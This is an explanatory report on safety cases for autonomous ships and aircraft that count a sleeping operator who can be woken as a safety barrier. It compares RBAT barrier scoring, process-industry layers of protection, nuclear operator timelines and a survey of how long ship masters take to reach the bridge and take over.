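# Safety cases that rely on a sleeping operator who can be woken

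## What a safety case is, and how a sleeping person comes to be part of one

A cargo ship is crossing the open ocean at night with nobody on the bridge, the room from which officers keep lookout and steer. Software holds the course and checks the radar and cameras. The officer responsible for the watch is asleep in a cabin. If another ship approaches in a way the software cannot handle, or an important sensor fails, an alarm should wake the officer, who then goes to the bridge and takes over. Merchant ships do not normally sail like this today, but several research projects are working toward it, and aircraft manufacturers have proposed something similar for airline pilots.

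Anyone who wants permission to run such a ship must persuade an authority that it is safe enough. In many industries, applicants do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The argument applies only to that use and setting, so a case for leaving the bridge empty in mid-Atlantic in clear weather does not cover the English Channel in fog. In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the *MASS Code*, a non-mandatory code for autonomous cargo ships. An applicant under the code does much the same thing, though the terms differ. The applicant describes how the ship will operate, assesses the risks and tests the measures against them, to show that the ship meets the level of safety expected of a conventional ship.

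IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) defines a hazard as a situation that could threaten human life, health, property or the environment. A hazard alone does no damage. *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Maritime Safety Agency, gives the example of a ship that loses its steering close to shore. The nearby shore is the hazard, the lost steering is an unsafe condition, and the ship runs aground unless something prevents it, such as a backup steering system or an officer who gets to the bridge in time. Each of these is a barrier (Kvinnesland and colleagues call it a "mitigation measure") if the safety case relies on it.

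The operational envelope is the set of conditions in which the automation can do its job without human help. For the ship with the sleeping officer, it might include clear visibility, a moderate sea, no traffic nearby and working sensors. A fallback state is a state, chosen in advance, that the ship enters when it can no longer stay inside that envelope, such as being stopped and holding position.

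Active human supervision means that a person watches the automation continuously and may intervene at any time. Passive human supervision means that nobody watches, but a person is available to intervene when an alarm sounds. Kvinnesland and colleagues see an advantage in active supervision where time is short, because the watcher already understands the situation. A sleeping officer can be part of a safety case because the definition of passive supervision requires the person to be available but does not require them to be awake. An officer reading in the mess and an officer in deep sleep both fit the definition, although they would arrive on the bridge in very different condition.

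### Where the arrangement appears

The precedent is the ship's engine room. For several decades ships have run with unattended engine rooms, mostly at night, while automation monitors the machinery and alerts an engineer on duty. According to *Join the Alert project* (2024), from the Dutch maritime research institute MARIN, this lets engineers do their maintenance by day and keep a healthier pattern of sleep. The duty engineer may therefore be in bed when the alarm sounds.

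In *B0* (2018), Lehtovaara and Tervo, two specialists at the engineering company ABB, proposed extending the idea to the bridge. The name continues a scale of bridge crews: B3 means an officer, a lookout and a helmsman; B2 means an officer and a lookout, for use at night in good conditions; B1 means an officer alone, for use by day in good conditions; and B0 means nobody. The officer could leave only when there was nothing to do, which required good weather, clear visibility, machinery fit for an unattended engine room, no fixed object ahead, no ship due to pass too close or too soon, and no radio traffic. Before leaving, the officer would test the navigation equipment and the alarms, confirm that the sea was clear out to a set range, and record all this in the log.

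From then on the equipment would have to keep checking those conditions, using at least two independent means for each measurement. Land on the horizon ahead would end the arrangement. The alarm would go to the officer first and then to the captain. An engine alarm serious enough to call an engineer back to the engine room would also call the officer back to the bridge, but a bridge alarm would not automatically call the engineer.

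Lehtovaara and Tervo illustrate the warning time with a radar that reaches up to 96 nautical miles. A ship doing 15 knots covers that distance in six hours and 24 minutes, or meets an oncoming ship of the same speed after three hours and 12 minutes. These times are generous because the curve of the earth hides most ships from radar until they are much closer. They also write about better rest and working hours closer to an office day, rather than specifically about sleep.

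B ZERO, a project funded by the German government, set out to navigate a cargo ship with an unattended bridge for up to eight hours, within a fixed operational envelope and only on the open sea. In *Quantitative Risk Assessment of a Periodically Unattended Bridge*, Yildiz, Constapel and colleagues (2023) describe one software module that senses the surroundings, another that decides on maneuvers, and an interface through which a human can take over. They write "unattended" rather than "uncrewed" because the crew is still on board. If the system meets a dangerous situation it cannot solve, it sounds an alarm to call a person to take control. Their comparison favored the unattended bridge over a conventional one. The safety argument depends partly on the person in the cabin, because their explanation for this result is that the automation and the crew would both have to fail.

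MARIN's own project, ALERT, began in April 2026 and will run for three years, with ABB and the classification society Lloyd's Register among its partners. MARIN pictures a virtual dome around the ship, with a larger dome meaning stricter conditions and an earlier warning. The project is meant to determine which bridge tasks to automate and which changes in traffic, equipment or weather should trigger a call, and to design a display that helps the returning officer understand the situation again. MARIN's *Alert* adds that the design must consider "the time needed to regain cognition". This is about as close as the shipping projects come to mentioning sleep. The partners want a proof of concept, approval for a trial at sea and a draft amendment to the international watchkeeping rules. When SWZ Maritime's *Alert JIP researches unattended navigation spaces* (2026) appeared in June, the team had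 started analysing bridge tasks.

A more direct example from aviation is extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), a proposal for airliners with two pilots in which one flies alone during cruise while the other sleeps. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, expect these segments to last 120 to 150 minutes. Each would begin with a briefing, and only if the automatic flight controls were engaged, there were no significant failures, and no trouble was foreseen in the weather or airspace. Unlike on the ship, somebody stays awake at the controls, so the sleeping pilot is a backup for both the automation and the other pilot. The pilot at the controls can wake the sleeping pilot for help with a failure, but if the pilot at the controls has collapsed, something else has to detect it and raise the alarm.

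### Why designers want it, and why others object

At sea the main argument is fatigue. Officers stand watches at irregular hours, often with nothing happening, and then work long days in port. MARIN says the resulting fatigue often causes accidents and near misses, and is one reason trained seafarers leave the profession. Two earlier research projects, Horizon and Martha, tried new watch schedules without cutting the total hours on watch, and by MARIN's account conditions on board did not improve much. Horizon's summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research results, singles out night watches, the last part of most watches, and difficult passages worked six hours on and six off as times when fatigue is a particular problem. If rearranging the hours on watch does little, the obvious next step is to cut them.

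Lehtovaara and Tervo also raise the problem of boredom. An officer crossing an ocean in fine weather can spend an entire shift looking at an empty radar screen and an empty sea, and may then react late when something appears. They believe, but offer no measurements to show, that an officer called to a specific danger will be more alert than one who has watched it build up slowly. This is plausible for an officer who was awake and doing other work, but much less obvious for one who was asleep a minute earlier.

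Reducing crew numbers is the more contentious motive. Rutten and colleagues write that eMCO aims to reduce the number of pilots that long-haul flights require. The ship projects keep their crews on board, but the freed hours need not go to rest. Fraunhofer CML, the German research center that developed B ZERO with its partners, describes on its project page officers carrying out "further activities" while the bridge is empty, and mentions the pressure on companies to cut operating costs. A ship operator that fills those eight hours with paperwork and maintenance can no longer justify the empty bridge as a way to reduce fatigue. The Nautical Institute is a professional body for mariners, and *MASS*, an article in its magazine Seaways, calls for adequate crewing of autonomous ships as a precaution.

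The objection in principle is that people may not cope when they have to step in at short notice. *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Frizell and Weir, 2024) starts from a point ABB would accept, that humans are bad at monitoring a process in which nothing happens, but draws a different conclusion. Automation tends to disengage suddenly and in the most complicated situations, so the person steps in at the worst moment with the least preparation. If the automation usually works, that person has also had little practice. If backup systems run first and fail, the person steps in even later, when more has broken. Frizell and Weir write that designs that assume a person will step in at short notice "may be setting the operator up to fail". They prefer automation that supports a person who stays in control, or automation trusted to finish the task alone.

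Frizell and Weir had warships in mind, where battle damage can force a handover in seconds. They object less strongly to a self-driving car that detects it is nearing the end of its approved route, because the driver has time to prepare and the car can pull over if the driver is not ready. A merchant ship on an empty ocean may have more time than either. So their objection does not rule out a sleeping officer, but it makes the safety case depend on early warning and on a fallback state that does not need the officer. A sleeping officer also fits awkwardly with the IMO's new code, under which crew responsible for autonomous functions should "always be able and prepared to take over" but should also get "ample time" to understand the situation first. Whether a sleeping officer counts as prepared probably depends on how much time the officer gets.

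### Three kinds of absent operator

Much of the published evidence about operators who fail to respond is about people other than the officer in the cabin, and is easily misapplied to that officer.

One kind of sleeping operator is the watchkeeper who falls asleep against the rules. Under the Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Watchkeeping on passenger ships and cargo ships* (1999), the officer of the watch must be physically present on the bridge or in a room directly attached to it, and is meant to be awake. Ships carry a watch alarm in case the officer is not. Under IMO's *Recommendation on Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)*, the alarm monitors activity on the bridge and alerts the captain or another qualified officer if the officer of the watch does not react. Seaways' *All Hands On Tech* (2026) says these alarms have undoubtedly woken sleeping officers,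 but also reports collisions and groundings on ships where the crew had not switched the alarm on. At three in the morning, the captain may well be asleep too. Ordinary ships therefore already depend on waking somebody, but only after the person on watch has failed to react.

Another is the operator who is awake and in position but not paying attention, such as an officer who looks at the radar screen without taking it in, or the driver of a partly automated car whose mind has wandered. Active supervision has lapsed without anyone planning it. The difficulty is in noticing the problem and getting back into the task, since this person does not have to wake up or travel anywhere. A reaction time measured for such a driver therefore leaves out most of what an officer asleep in the cabin has to do.

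This report is about the designed sleeper, an operator whose sleep the designers have allowed for in the safety case. They know when the sleep may happen and roughly where, so sleeping breaks no rule and is not a lapse. Yildiz and colleagues, who took many of their failure probabilities from older studies, list "asleep" beside alcohol and distraction among the basic events in their fault trees (diagrams that trace a failure back to its causes). They drew that event from 1993 work on ships colliding with offshore platforms. It belongs there for a conventional watch, but a designed sleeper is normally asleep at the start, and the failure is not waking, or waking and not coping.

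### From detection to action

On the ship with the empty bridge, seven things have to happen in order. The equipment must detect that something is wrong, or that the ship is about to leave its operational envelope. It must then alert the officer, which requires a working alarm in the right cabin. The officer must wake, reach the controls (perhaps up several flights of stairs in the dark), understand the situation, decide what to do, and act.

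To understand the situation, the officer has to see what is out there, grasp what it means and predict what will happen next. Frizell and Weir take these three levels of situation awareness from a 1995 paper by the engineer Mica Endsley. The officer must then decide what to do, such as turn or slow down, and act early enough for a heavy ship to respond. A loud alarm does not help if the radar missed the other vessel, and an officer who reaches the bridge within two minutes can still turn the wrong way.

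## The conditions a person must meet to count as a barrier

Even if an officer could complete all seven steps, someone must still decide whether the safety case may count the officer as a barrier, and how much credit to give. RBAT is one procedure for this. DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships, wrote it for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), and the April 2025 revision has 19 steps. The analyst describes what the ship does and which tasks software performs, then works out how each task could fail and how bad the worst outcome would be. The analyst then carries out the mitigation analysis, which involves looking for barriers and deciding which of them count.

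The analyst mostly counts barriers and does not have to estimate probabilities, which Kvinnesland, Hoem and Parker (2024), in *RBAT Part 3*, list as one of the method's strengths. The probability of a software fault is hard to estimate. Engineers can use records of other pumps to predict how often a type of pump will break, but a programming error is typically present from the first day and stays hidden until particular circumstances trigger it.

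### How the credit adds up

The analyst first assesses how well the failed system can handle its own faults. Many control systems can detect some of these faults, isolate the faulty part and switch to a spare. Kvinnesland and colleagues rate this ability as Moderate at best, the second-lowest of six levels of effectiveness, because the original fault can also disable the self-check. For example, a program may overwrite the memory that its own error detection uses. A system with little or no ability to check itself is rated Low.

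To count, a barrier must be able to prevent the accident whatever caused the failure. Each barrier that counts normally adds one level to the total, so one barrier raises it from Moderate to Medium, two to High, three to Very high and four to Extremely high. A designer with strong evidence can argue for more than one level per barrier. For instance, an emergency stop that meets a demanding machinery standard may add two levels. The analyst then combines the total with the severity of the accident and the ship's exposure to the danger in a risk matrix.

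When assessing a barrier, the analyst must assume that the earlier ones had no effect. Kvinnesland and colleagues give the example of a ship that is holding position with its thrusters and suddenly drives off. If the crew try to take manual control and fail, the next barrier has to cope with a ship that is still driving off.

### Five tests and a yes-or-no verdict

A barrier must pass five tests. Functionality means that the barrier would prevent the accident if used as intended. Integrity means that it is available, in good condition and reliable in the expected circumstances. Robustness means that it still works after the failure, despite any disturbance the failure causes. Independence means that it does not depend on whatever has already failed. Human involvement means that, where people have a role, the design lets them perform it reliably.

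A sleeping officer often passes the functionality test, since an officer on the bridge can turn or stop a ship. Integrity requires that the cabin alarm work and that the officer be in the cabin and fit for duty. Robustness is a problem if the same power failure that stops the navigation computer also silences the alarm or darkens the stairs.

For human involvement, the analyst asks whether the operator can

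- perceive the situation,
- make sense of it and predict what will happen next,
- choose a course of action, and
- carry it out.

The analyst looks for hindrances to the operator's action. Information may be missing, misleading, easy to miss or too plentiful. The operator may have to interpret a lot of it, or choose between conflicting goals with a procedure that does not fit the situation. There may be too little time, too little practice to maintain the necessary skills, or no chance to correct a mistake. Several of these could clearly affect an operator who was asleep when the trouble began. But a hindrance disqualifies the barrier only if it is severe enough to argue that the operator's action will fail. If that is uncertain, Kvinnesland and colleagues recommend a separate human reliability analysis, which examines the task in detail and can estimate how often people get it wrong.

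A barrier either qualifies or does not. The analyst qualifies it when confident that it passes every test for every relevant cause, and the people who review and approve the analysis must share that confidence. If the evidence indicates that the barrier fails a test, the analyst removes it and notes why. Early in a design, the analyst may have to rely on assumptions, such as that the officer will reach the bridge within ten minutes of the alarm. Kvinnesland and colleagues treat assumptions as safety requirements, because the credit given to the barrier may be invalid if they are wrong. Someone should therefore eventually measure how long the officer takes to reach the bridge.

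A yes-or-no verdict gives no partial credit. An officer who copes on nine nights out of ten adds one level, and so does one who copes on 99 out of 100, provided the analyst is confident enough in both. The officer reading in the mess can also earn the same level as the officer in deep sleep. This keeps the method simple, but many of the things that matter about a sleeping person vary by degree.

### Whether an available person must be awake

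Passive supervision requires an "available" person, which Kvinnesland and colleagues define in a footnote as someone in "close enough proximity to intervene". An officer asleep one deck below the bridge therefore meets this test of distance, even though an officer awake at the far end of a long ship might not.

The rest of the method description does not require the person to be awake or mention sleep or fatigue. An analyst could still reject a sleeping officer, because under the definition of passive supervision the person is also expected to intervene successfully. The analyst also has to record limits on each barrier, including time, manpower and whether it works by day or night, and could note the officer's sleep there. But the factors that Kvinnesland and colleagues name as affecting human performance are things like alarms, control panels, procedures and training, so nothing in the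 method would prompt an analyst to consider sleep.

This is probably because DNV had other operators in mind. For EMSA's *Testing of RBAT on Specific Cases of MASS Concepts* (2022), DNV's specialists tried an earlier version of the method on three designs. Two were uncrewed fleets, one of cargo ships and one of small passenger ferries, that operators supervised from a control center. The third was a fleet of car ferries with people on the bridge. The worked examples in the 2025 revision also rely on an operator in a remote control center, who would presumably be on shift and awake. An officer asleep on board is therefore outside the cases for which DNV developed the method.

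The method does favor active supervision in one respect. Kvinnesland and colleagues consider passive supervision best suited to cases with enough time, and say that in many scenarios it will reduce effectiveness by one level. Unlike a sleeping officer, someone who is watching can compare the camera picture, the radar and the chart, and notice a danger for which no alarm exists. The analyst may credit this as a barrier, but only once per scenario.

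Kvinnesland and colleagues give the example of a ship that has no valid voyage plan and may run aground. The navigation system can turn or stop the ship when its collision and grounding avoidance equipment gives a warning. An operator ashore can notice from the camera, radar and chart that something is wrong. The electronic chart can also sound a grounding alarm, to which the operator should respond. Kvinnesland and colleagues credit the navigation system's maneuver and the operator's own observation, for a total of High. They give the chart alarm no credit because it might fail from the same cause as the navigation system's maneuver. If a sleeping officer replaced the operator, the total would drop to Medium, because nobody would be observing and the chart alarm would still get no credit.

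### Independence and common causes

The chart alarm in that example loses its credit to a possible common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several things that ought to fail separately. Kvinnesland and colleagues suggest looking for common causes from four angles:

| Angle | What the analyst looks for | Example on a ship with a sleeping officer |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Shared parts | The navigation software and the alarm software run on the same computer |
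| Environment | One outside event that affects both | A fire or flood damages the navigation computer and the cabin alarm's wiring |
| Structure | Dependence on the same supporting system | The navigation computer and the cabin alarm use the same power supply |
| Mechanisms | The same requirements or design | Two radars of the same model filter out the same weak echo |

Buying the second device from another manufacturer does not always help. Two satellite positioning receivers may contain different electronics and still fail together on a signal that neither design team expected, because both teams worked to similar requirements. Kvinnesland and colleagues prefer a different approach, such as checking satellite positions against an inertial system, which calculates position from the ship's own motion.

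An alarm from the failed system gets no separate credit because Kvinnesland and colleagues count it as part of the system's self-checking, which the Moderate rating already covers. An alarm from another system can support a barrier, but only if that system can detect the danger when the failed one gives no warning. It might check the data it receives from the failed system, compare several sources, or observe the ship's actual behavior. Checking the data catches messages that are late, corrupt or absurd, but catching a command to steer an ordinary course that leads onto a reef requires observing where the ship is going.

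The rule for people is less strict. One person can take part in several barriers, but the analyst may not count more of those barriers than there are independent ways of detecting the problem. If three alarms depend on the same radar, the analyst may count the officer who answers them only once.

The reasoning behind this comes from navigation. Often the ship is fully under control but heading for the wrong place, so the hard part is noticing the error. An operator might have a joystick, direct control of the thrusters and an emergency shutdown, but these add nothing if nobody realizes the ship needs to stop. When a failure is obvious, such as the loss of all position information, the analyst instead counts the independent ways to bring the ship under control.

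This seems reasonable for an operator at a desk, since detection is probably the weak point. It is less convincing for a sleeping officer, who may fail to respond even when every detector works. Kvinnesland and colleagues allow for a risk analysis or a regulator to require an additional human supervisor, but they do not say that a sleeping officer is a reason for one.

### What the process industry demands of an operator

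Fuel depots and chemical plants also rely on people to answer alarms, and some of their rules are stricter. Their analysts commonly use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), in which a layer is much the same as a barrier. The analyst estimates how often a dangerous event will begin and multiplies that frequency by the chance that each independent layer fails. If a tank starts to overfill once every ten years and the operator fails to stop it one time in ten, it will overflow about once in a hundred years.

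After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, the Process Safety Leadership Group (2009), in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, set out when an operator's response counts as a layer of protection. The layer consists of a sensor, a device that sounds the alarm, an operator and whatever the operator uses to stop the flow, such as a valve. For complete independence, all four must be different from those in the other layers and from anything involved in the original failure. If any is shared, the analyst should leave the operator's response out of a simple analysis and may include it only in a more detailed one.

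Like RBAT, these rules give no credit to the failed system's own alarm. If the gauge on a tank sticks, an alarm from that gauge cannot count as protection. Process Improvement Institute (2026), an American consultancy, gives the example of a plant that draws liquid from several storage vessels, where an operator may fail to switch away from a nearly empty one in time. The consultancy gives no credit to the existing low-level alarm because it is "part of the cause". It accepts an alarm from a separate safety system as a possible layer of protection, because the operator would have more than an hour to switch.

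The operator must also have enough time to respond. The Process Safety Leadership Group divides the response into observing, diagnosing, planning and acting, and requires the operator to finish all four before the process passes "the point of no return". It sets no universal minimum and wants each site to work out the available time from its own circumstances. Its worked examples allow two, five or ten minutes. The ten-minute figure comes from a company that timed its staff in emergency exercises and then chose a cautious value for all its tanks. In the group's example tank, the level would rise 0.4 meters in ten minutes, so the alarm must sound at least 0.4 meters below the overfill level. *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, a guide from the consultancy The Petro Solutions, gives 10 to 15 minutes as the typical minimum in company procedures when the operator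 can respond from the control room.

None of these times includes waking up. The group says that observing an alarm is quick "so long as an operator is present." Petro Solutions explicitly requires an operator to be present and warns that a site without continuous staffing may not meet this condition. A sleeping officer is on the ship but not at the controls. RBAT's definition of "available" allows this, but these rules do not seem to cover it.

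Safety cases usually credit an operator with reducing risk by a factor of ten. In *Control systems*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives one in ten as the typical chance that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action. It considers one in a hundred achievable only with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and continued checks on all three. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, anyone who claims more than a factor of ten must treat the whole arrangement, including the operator, as a safety system under a more demanding standard.

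*Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool for showing whether even a single credit, the factor of ten, is justified. For safety alarms, HSE recommends a written response that is simple, obvious and always the same, and that the operator has been trained to carry out. Closing a valve can meet those conditions, but an officer who has just woken to find another vessel ahead may have to choose between turning and slowing down, depending on what the other vessel does. The Process Safety Leadership Group also wants continuing proof that people can perform, including some equivalent of the functional tests run on hardware. On the ship, that would presumably mean setting off the alarm on some nights without telling the officer in advance.

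Kvinnesland and colleagues took RBAT's one-level rule from IEC 61511, an international standard for safety systems in the process industry, specifically from its scheme for functions that are seldom needed. They attach no number to a level, but the rule's origin suggests a factor of about ten. HSE puts the limit for "seldom" at once a year. An alarm that wakes an officer on every crossing is well past that limit, so the default credit looks too generous. An officer who is called fifty times a year and fails one time in ten would mishandle five calls a year. For functions in frequent use, Kvinnesland and colleagues allow a calculation based on how many hours a year the ship needs the barrier and how many hours the barrier is out of order.

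The rules differ most on whether a person who caused the problem can also count as a barrier against it. The Process Safety Leadership Group recommends, as the simplest and most cautious approach, giving an operator whose own mistake started the problem no credit for responding to the alarm. If an officer sets the radar alarm's range too short and goes to bed, this approach would not count on the same officer to rescue the ship, whereas RBAT does not exclude it.

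### Scoring a missed fishing boat

Suppose the ship with the empty bridge is crossing the ocean at night, with a small fishing boat ahead. The navigation software, which both interprets the sensors and chooses the course, fails to recognize the boat. Everything else on the ship works, and it could easily turn away. The software has ordinary self-checks, so the RBAT score starts at Moderate. The person on call is the master, the captain of a merchant ship.

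| Arrangement | RBAT | Layer of protection analysis |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The navigation software's own alarm wakes the master | No added level (stays at Moderate) | No credit |
| (b) A separate radar alarm wakes the master | One level (Medium), if it passes all five tests | Up to a factor of ten, if it meets the conditions |
| (c) A bridge camera that nobody watches | No added level (stays at Moderate) | No credit |

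The alarm in (a) will probably stay silent because the software has not recognized the boat. It might sound for another reason, such as the software detecting a frozen camera image. That would be useful, but the Moderate rating already includes this kind of self-check.

Whether (b) merits its level depends on why the software failed to detect the boat. If the radar picked up an echo and the software classified it as a wave, a separate radar alarm that classifies echoes independently could catch the mistake. If the boat gave no usable echo, a second radar may miss it too. Kvinnesland and colleagues warn that kayaks and similar craft may not appear on radar, in which case no radar alarm will sound, and a low boat made of wood or fiberglass may be nearly as hard to detect. Since a barrier has to work whatever the cause, the analyst should split the case in two, scoring it Medium if the boat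 gives a clear echo and leaving it at Moderate otherwise. Even the Medium score requires the alarm to sound early enough for the master to wake, reach the bridge, find the boat and turn.

The camera in (c) may show the boat's lights perfectly, but nothing detects the boat if nobody is on the bridge. The camera would support a barrier worth one level if an officer there were comparing its picture with the radar. A master who looks at the feed on a cabin screen before going to sleep does not change the score, because the Process Safety Leadership Group gives no credit for occasional, informal checks. The camera might count for one level if it could sound an alarm and had its own recognition software, sufficiently different from the navigation software. It would also help the master understand the situation after waking, but that improves (b) rather than adding another barrier.

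Suppose the ship has both the radar alarm and a camera with its own alarm, each of which wakes the master. If the two ways of detecting the boat are independent, RBAT allows two levels, for a total of High. A simple layer of protection analysis would allow only one credit, because both alarms need the same person. As an example with invented numbers, let each detector miss the boat one time in ten, and let the master fail to respond properly one time in ten, whichever alarm sounds. One alarm with the master then fails 19 times in 100. Two such systems would both fail about 4 times in 100 if they were fully independent, each with its own master. Because they share the master, the figure is about 11, and adding more alarms cannot bring it below 10.

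If the camera alarm were connected to the chief officer's cabin instead, the two barriers would no longer depend on the same person, though both officers would still use the same rudder. RBAT permits the shared rudder because the steering is in constant use, so the crew would already know if it had failed. The stricter process industry rule would require a more detailed analysis before crediting both officers as barriers.

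## Available time against required time

Two times determine whether the separate radar alarm warns the ship's master about the fishing boat early enough. Available time runs from when the equipment can first detect the boat until the last moment when a turn would still avoid it. Required time is how long the steps after detection take, from alerting the master to turning the ship. The master can work as a barrier only if the available time is longer than the required time.

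### Adding up the two times

At sea, available time depends mostly on distance and speed. Suppose the ship is doing 15 knots and the fishing boat is drifting. The radar can pick out the boat at three nautical miles, and the ship must begin its turn at least one mile away. That leaves two miles, which the ship covers in eight minutes. If the boat is motoring toward the ship at 5 knots, the available time falls to six minutes. If the boat is drifting and the ship slows to 10 knots, it rises to 12. The ship's operator can therefore give a sleeping master more time by slowing the ship as well as by fitting a better radar.

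Required time is a sum:

required time = alerting + waking + reaching the bridge + understanding + deciding + acting

The required time includes alerting because the alarm may not sound at once. The software may need several sweeps of the radar to confirm that an echo is real, and the ship keeps moving meanwhile. A heavy ship is also slow to turn, but in this example the one-mile limit already allows for that, so acting ends once the master has put the rudder over. Adding the slow turn to the required time as well would count it twice. If neither the limit nor the required time included it, the ship could hit the boat while turning.

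A one-minute delay at any step adds one minute to the required time. Moving the master's cabin closer to the bridge might save one minute, and a display that makes the danger obvious might save two.

### Response deadline and maximum response time

*Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* (Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl, 2021) classifies autonomous ships by comparing the time available with the time an operator needs. The maximum response time is the longest an operator will need to reach the controls, gain situation awareness and be ready to act. The response deadline is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship safe alone. The operator may leave the controls as long as the deadline is longer than the maximum response time. Since the response time ends when the operator is ready to act, the ship must still have room to maneuver when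 the deadline expires.

The automation must also be able to calculate how long it can control the ship without the operator. Some systems can keep control for a while but cannot calculate for how long. Rødseth and colleagues would let an operator leave such a system for short periods and judge when to return. A sleeping operator cannot make that judgment, so a system of this kind does not justify letting the operator sleep.

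Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, define the deadline slightly differently, as how far ahead the automation can reliably predict that it will not need the operator. The automation therefore has to alert the operator well before it reaches its limit. In the car industry, the approved operating conditions end where the driver must take over immediately. A ship with nobody at the controls has to stay within narrower conditions that leave time to fetch someone. Rødseth and Wennersberg call this "constrained autonomy". In their example, somebody has to watch an ordinary autopilot continuously in waters with obstacles, but if the autopilot is connected to an anti-collision radar that gives enough warning, nobody has to watch until the alarm sounds.

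How much warning an operator needs depends on whether they are asleep or awake. Both papers suggest about 20 minutes for a sleeping crew, and the 2021 paper suggests about one minute for a crew who are awake but busy. The same ship in the same water could therefore be safe while the officer reads nearby but unsafe while the officer sleeps. Rødseth and Wennersberg think 20 minutes of warning may be feasible on the open sea in fair weather, with a good long-range radar. Two ships approaching head-on at 15 knots each close ten miles in that time, so the alarm would have to sound at ten miles plus the room needed to turn. An alarm at that range seems realistic for a large ship, but the radar detects the fishing boat at three miles, which gives less than half the required warning.

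The weak point is the 20-minute figure. Rødseth and colleagues call their times rough indications and say that the real values will depend on operating procedures. Neither paper derives the figure from measurements of sleeping crews. Timing responses also cannot establish a true maximum, because the next response may be slower. In practice, a "maximum response time" is a time that operators will rarely exceed, and the safety case has to specify how often they are expected to exceed it.

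### Timelines in nuclear power plants

The nuclear industry has a longer history of checking whether people can act in time. A fire in a nuclear power plant can disable the equipment that operators normally use to shut the reactor down safely, and some plants plan to send people out of the control room to work valves and switches by hand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote a guide, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), to help its staff decide when a plant may rely on such manual actions.

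The analyst draws a timeline that starts at the first sign of the fire, so any time the fire spent growing unnoticed is not available to the operators. During diagnosis, the operators confirm the fire, locate it and, if necessary, work out what to do. Implementation follows, and includes briefing the people who will go, collecting tools and protective equipment, traveling to the valve, turning it and checking that this worked. The timeline ends at the point where the action would be too late, and the margin is the time between completing the action and that point. If the fire could damage the equipment at any time, the analyst assumes the damage happens at the moment that leaves the operators the least time to respond.

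The guide distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action is feasible if people can complete it in the available time, so a crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that it is feasible. An action is reliable if different crews can do it repeatedly, in varying conditions, with a high success rate. A sea trial in which one officer reaches the bridge in time on one night would show only that the arrangement is feasible.

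To show feasibility, a plant has to stage a demonstration. The NRC wants a randomly selected crew, rather than the one that trained most recently, and the tools left where they normally are. Nobody should loosen a valve wheel beforehand if it is usually stiff. People should start from where they would typically be, which presumably means in bed and asleep for an operator whom the safety case allows to sleep.

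To show reliability, the plant also needs spare time, because a demonstration leaves out much of what slows people down in a real fire. A door may be locked, a radio may fail, and there may be smoke, noise and water on the floor. People also differ in strength, memory and how they react to pressure. In 2004 a panel of experts worked through several scenarios, and the results suggested doubling the demonstrated time, so a plant whose crew took 10 minutes would need 20 minutes available. The NRC reports this factor of two as an illustration and does not require it.

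Under the guide, a brief justification may be enough when several hours are available and the task is simple. The analysis has to be much more rigorous when the task is complicated and there are tens of minutes at most, and NRC accepts that in such cases a pass/fail comparison of available and required time may not settle the question. A call to the bridge to avoid a collision is in this second group.

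If people cannot act in time, the alternative is to automate the action. NRC's *Item B-17* traces the search for a time criterion back to 1978, including the question of when automatic equipment should replace the operator. According to GlobalSpec, a catalog of technical standards, the American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 sets requirements for deciding whether an operator may perform a safety action or whether the plant needs automatic protection or a new design.

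### How long masters say they take

For ships, the closest thing to data is a survey from Gdynia Maritime University in Poland. For *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), Wróbel, Formela and colleagues asked 47 qualified master mariners about occasions when a junior officer had called them to the bridge. They reasoned that, to the master, an ordinary ship already resembles an autonomous one, because it runs without the master until somebody calls, and the master then has to find out what is going on and take over.

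Thirty-eight of the 47 masters had received emergency calls, on average about 11 in a career. The most common reasons were a threat of collision (44%), technical failures (25%), heavy traffic (21%) and bad weather (14%). The masters estimated how long they need to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. They also described their most recent and most stressful emergency calls and estimated how much time they had in each.

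| Type of call | Average time to reach the bridge and understand the situation | Average time budget |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies in general | 2.9 minutes (longest answer 10) | – |
| Routine calls in general | 6.1 minutes (longest answer 30) | – |
| Most recent emergency | 3.2 minutes | 10.3 minutes |
| Most stressful emergency | 3.1 minutes | 8.1 minutes |

Masters took about as long to respond in their most stressful emergency as in their most recent one, although they had less time to spare. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that masters come as fast as they can and judge the urgency once they arrive. That seems right for emergencies, but the response times masters reported for routine calls are twice as long. An alarm that sounds the same for a minor fault as for an imminent collision might therefore delay the response by several minutes. Years of service had practically no correlation with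 declared response time.

Nine masters estimated that they would need five minutes to respond to an emergency. Eight of them had last served on container ships, which are fast. At 18 knots, a ship travels 1.5 nautical miles in the five minutes between the call and the master being ready to make a decision.

The masters also rated the help they got in 37 of the most stressful cases. They rated the junior officer's handover effective in 27 cases, partly effective in nine and ineffective in one. They rated the bridge's alarms and messages effective in 18, partly effective in eight and ineffective in 11. On an empty bridge, a master would have to rely entirely on the alarms and displays for the handover. A colleague can mention that the other ship has just changed course twice and is not answering the radio. The 3.1 minutes come from masters who mostly had such a colleague, so a master who arrives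 on an empty bridge will probably need longer to understand the same situation.

Masters most often named calls to avoid a collision as the most stressful, even though they had probably dealt with many of them. Wróbel and colleagues think the junior officers may have called too late. Nobody mentioned fire when asked for the usual reasons for a call, but several masters named it when asked about their most stressful one. A designer who asks experienced officers what should trigger the alarm could easily leave out fire in the same way.

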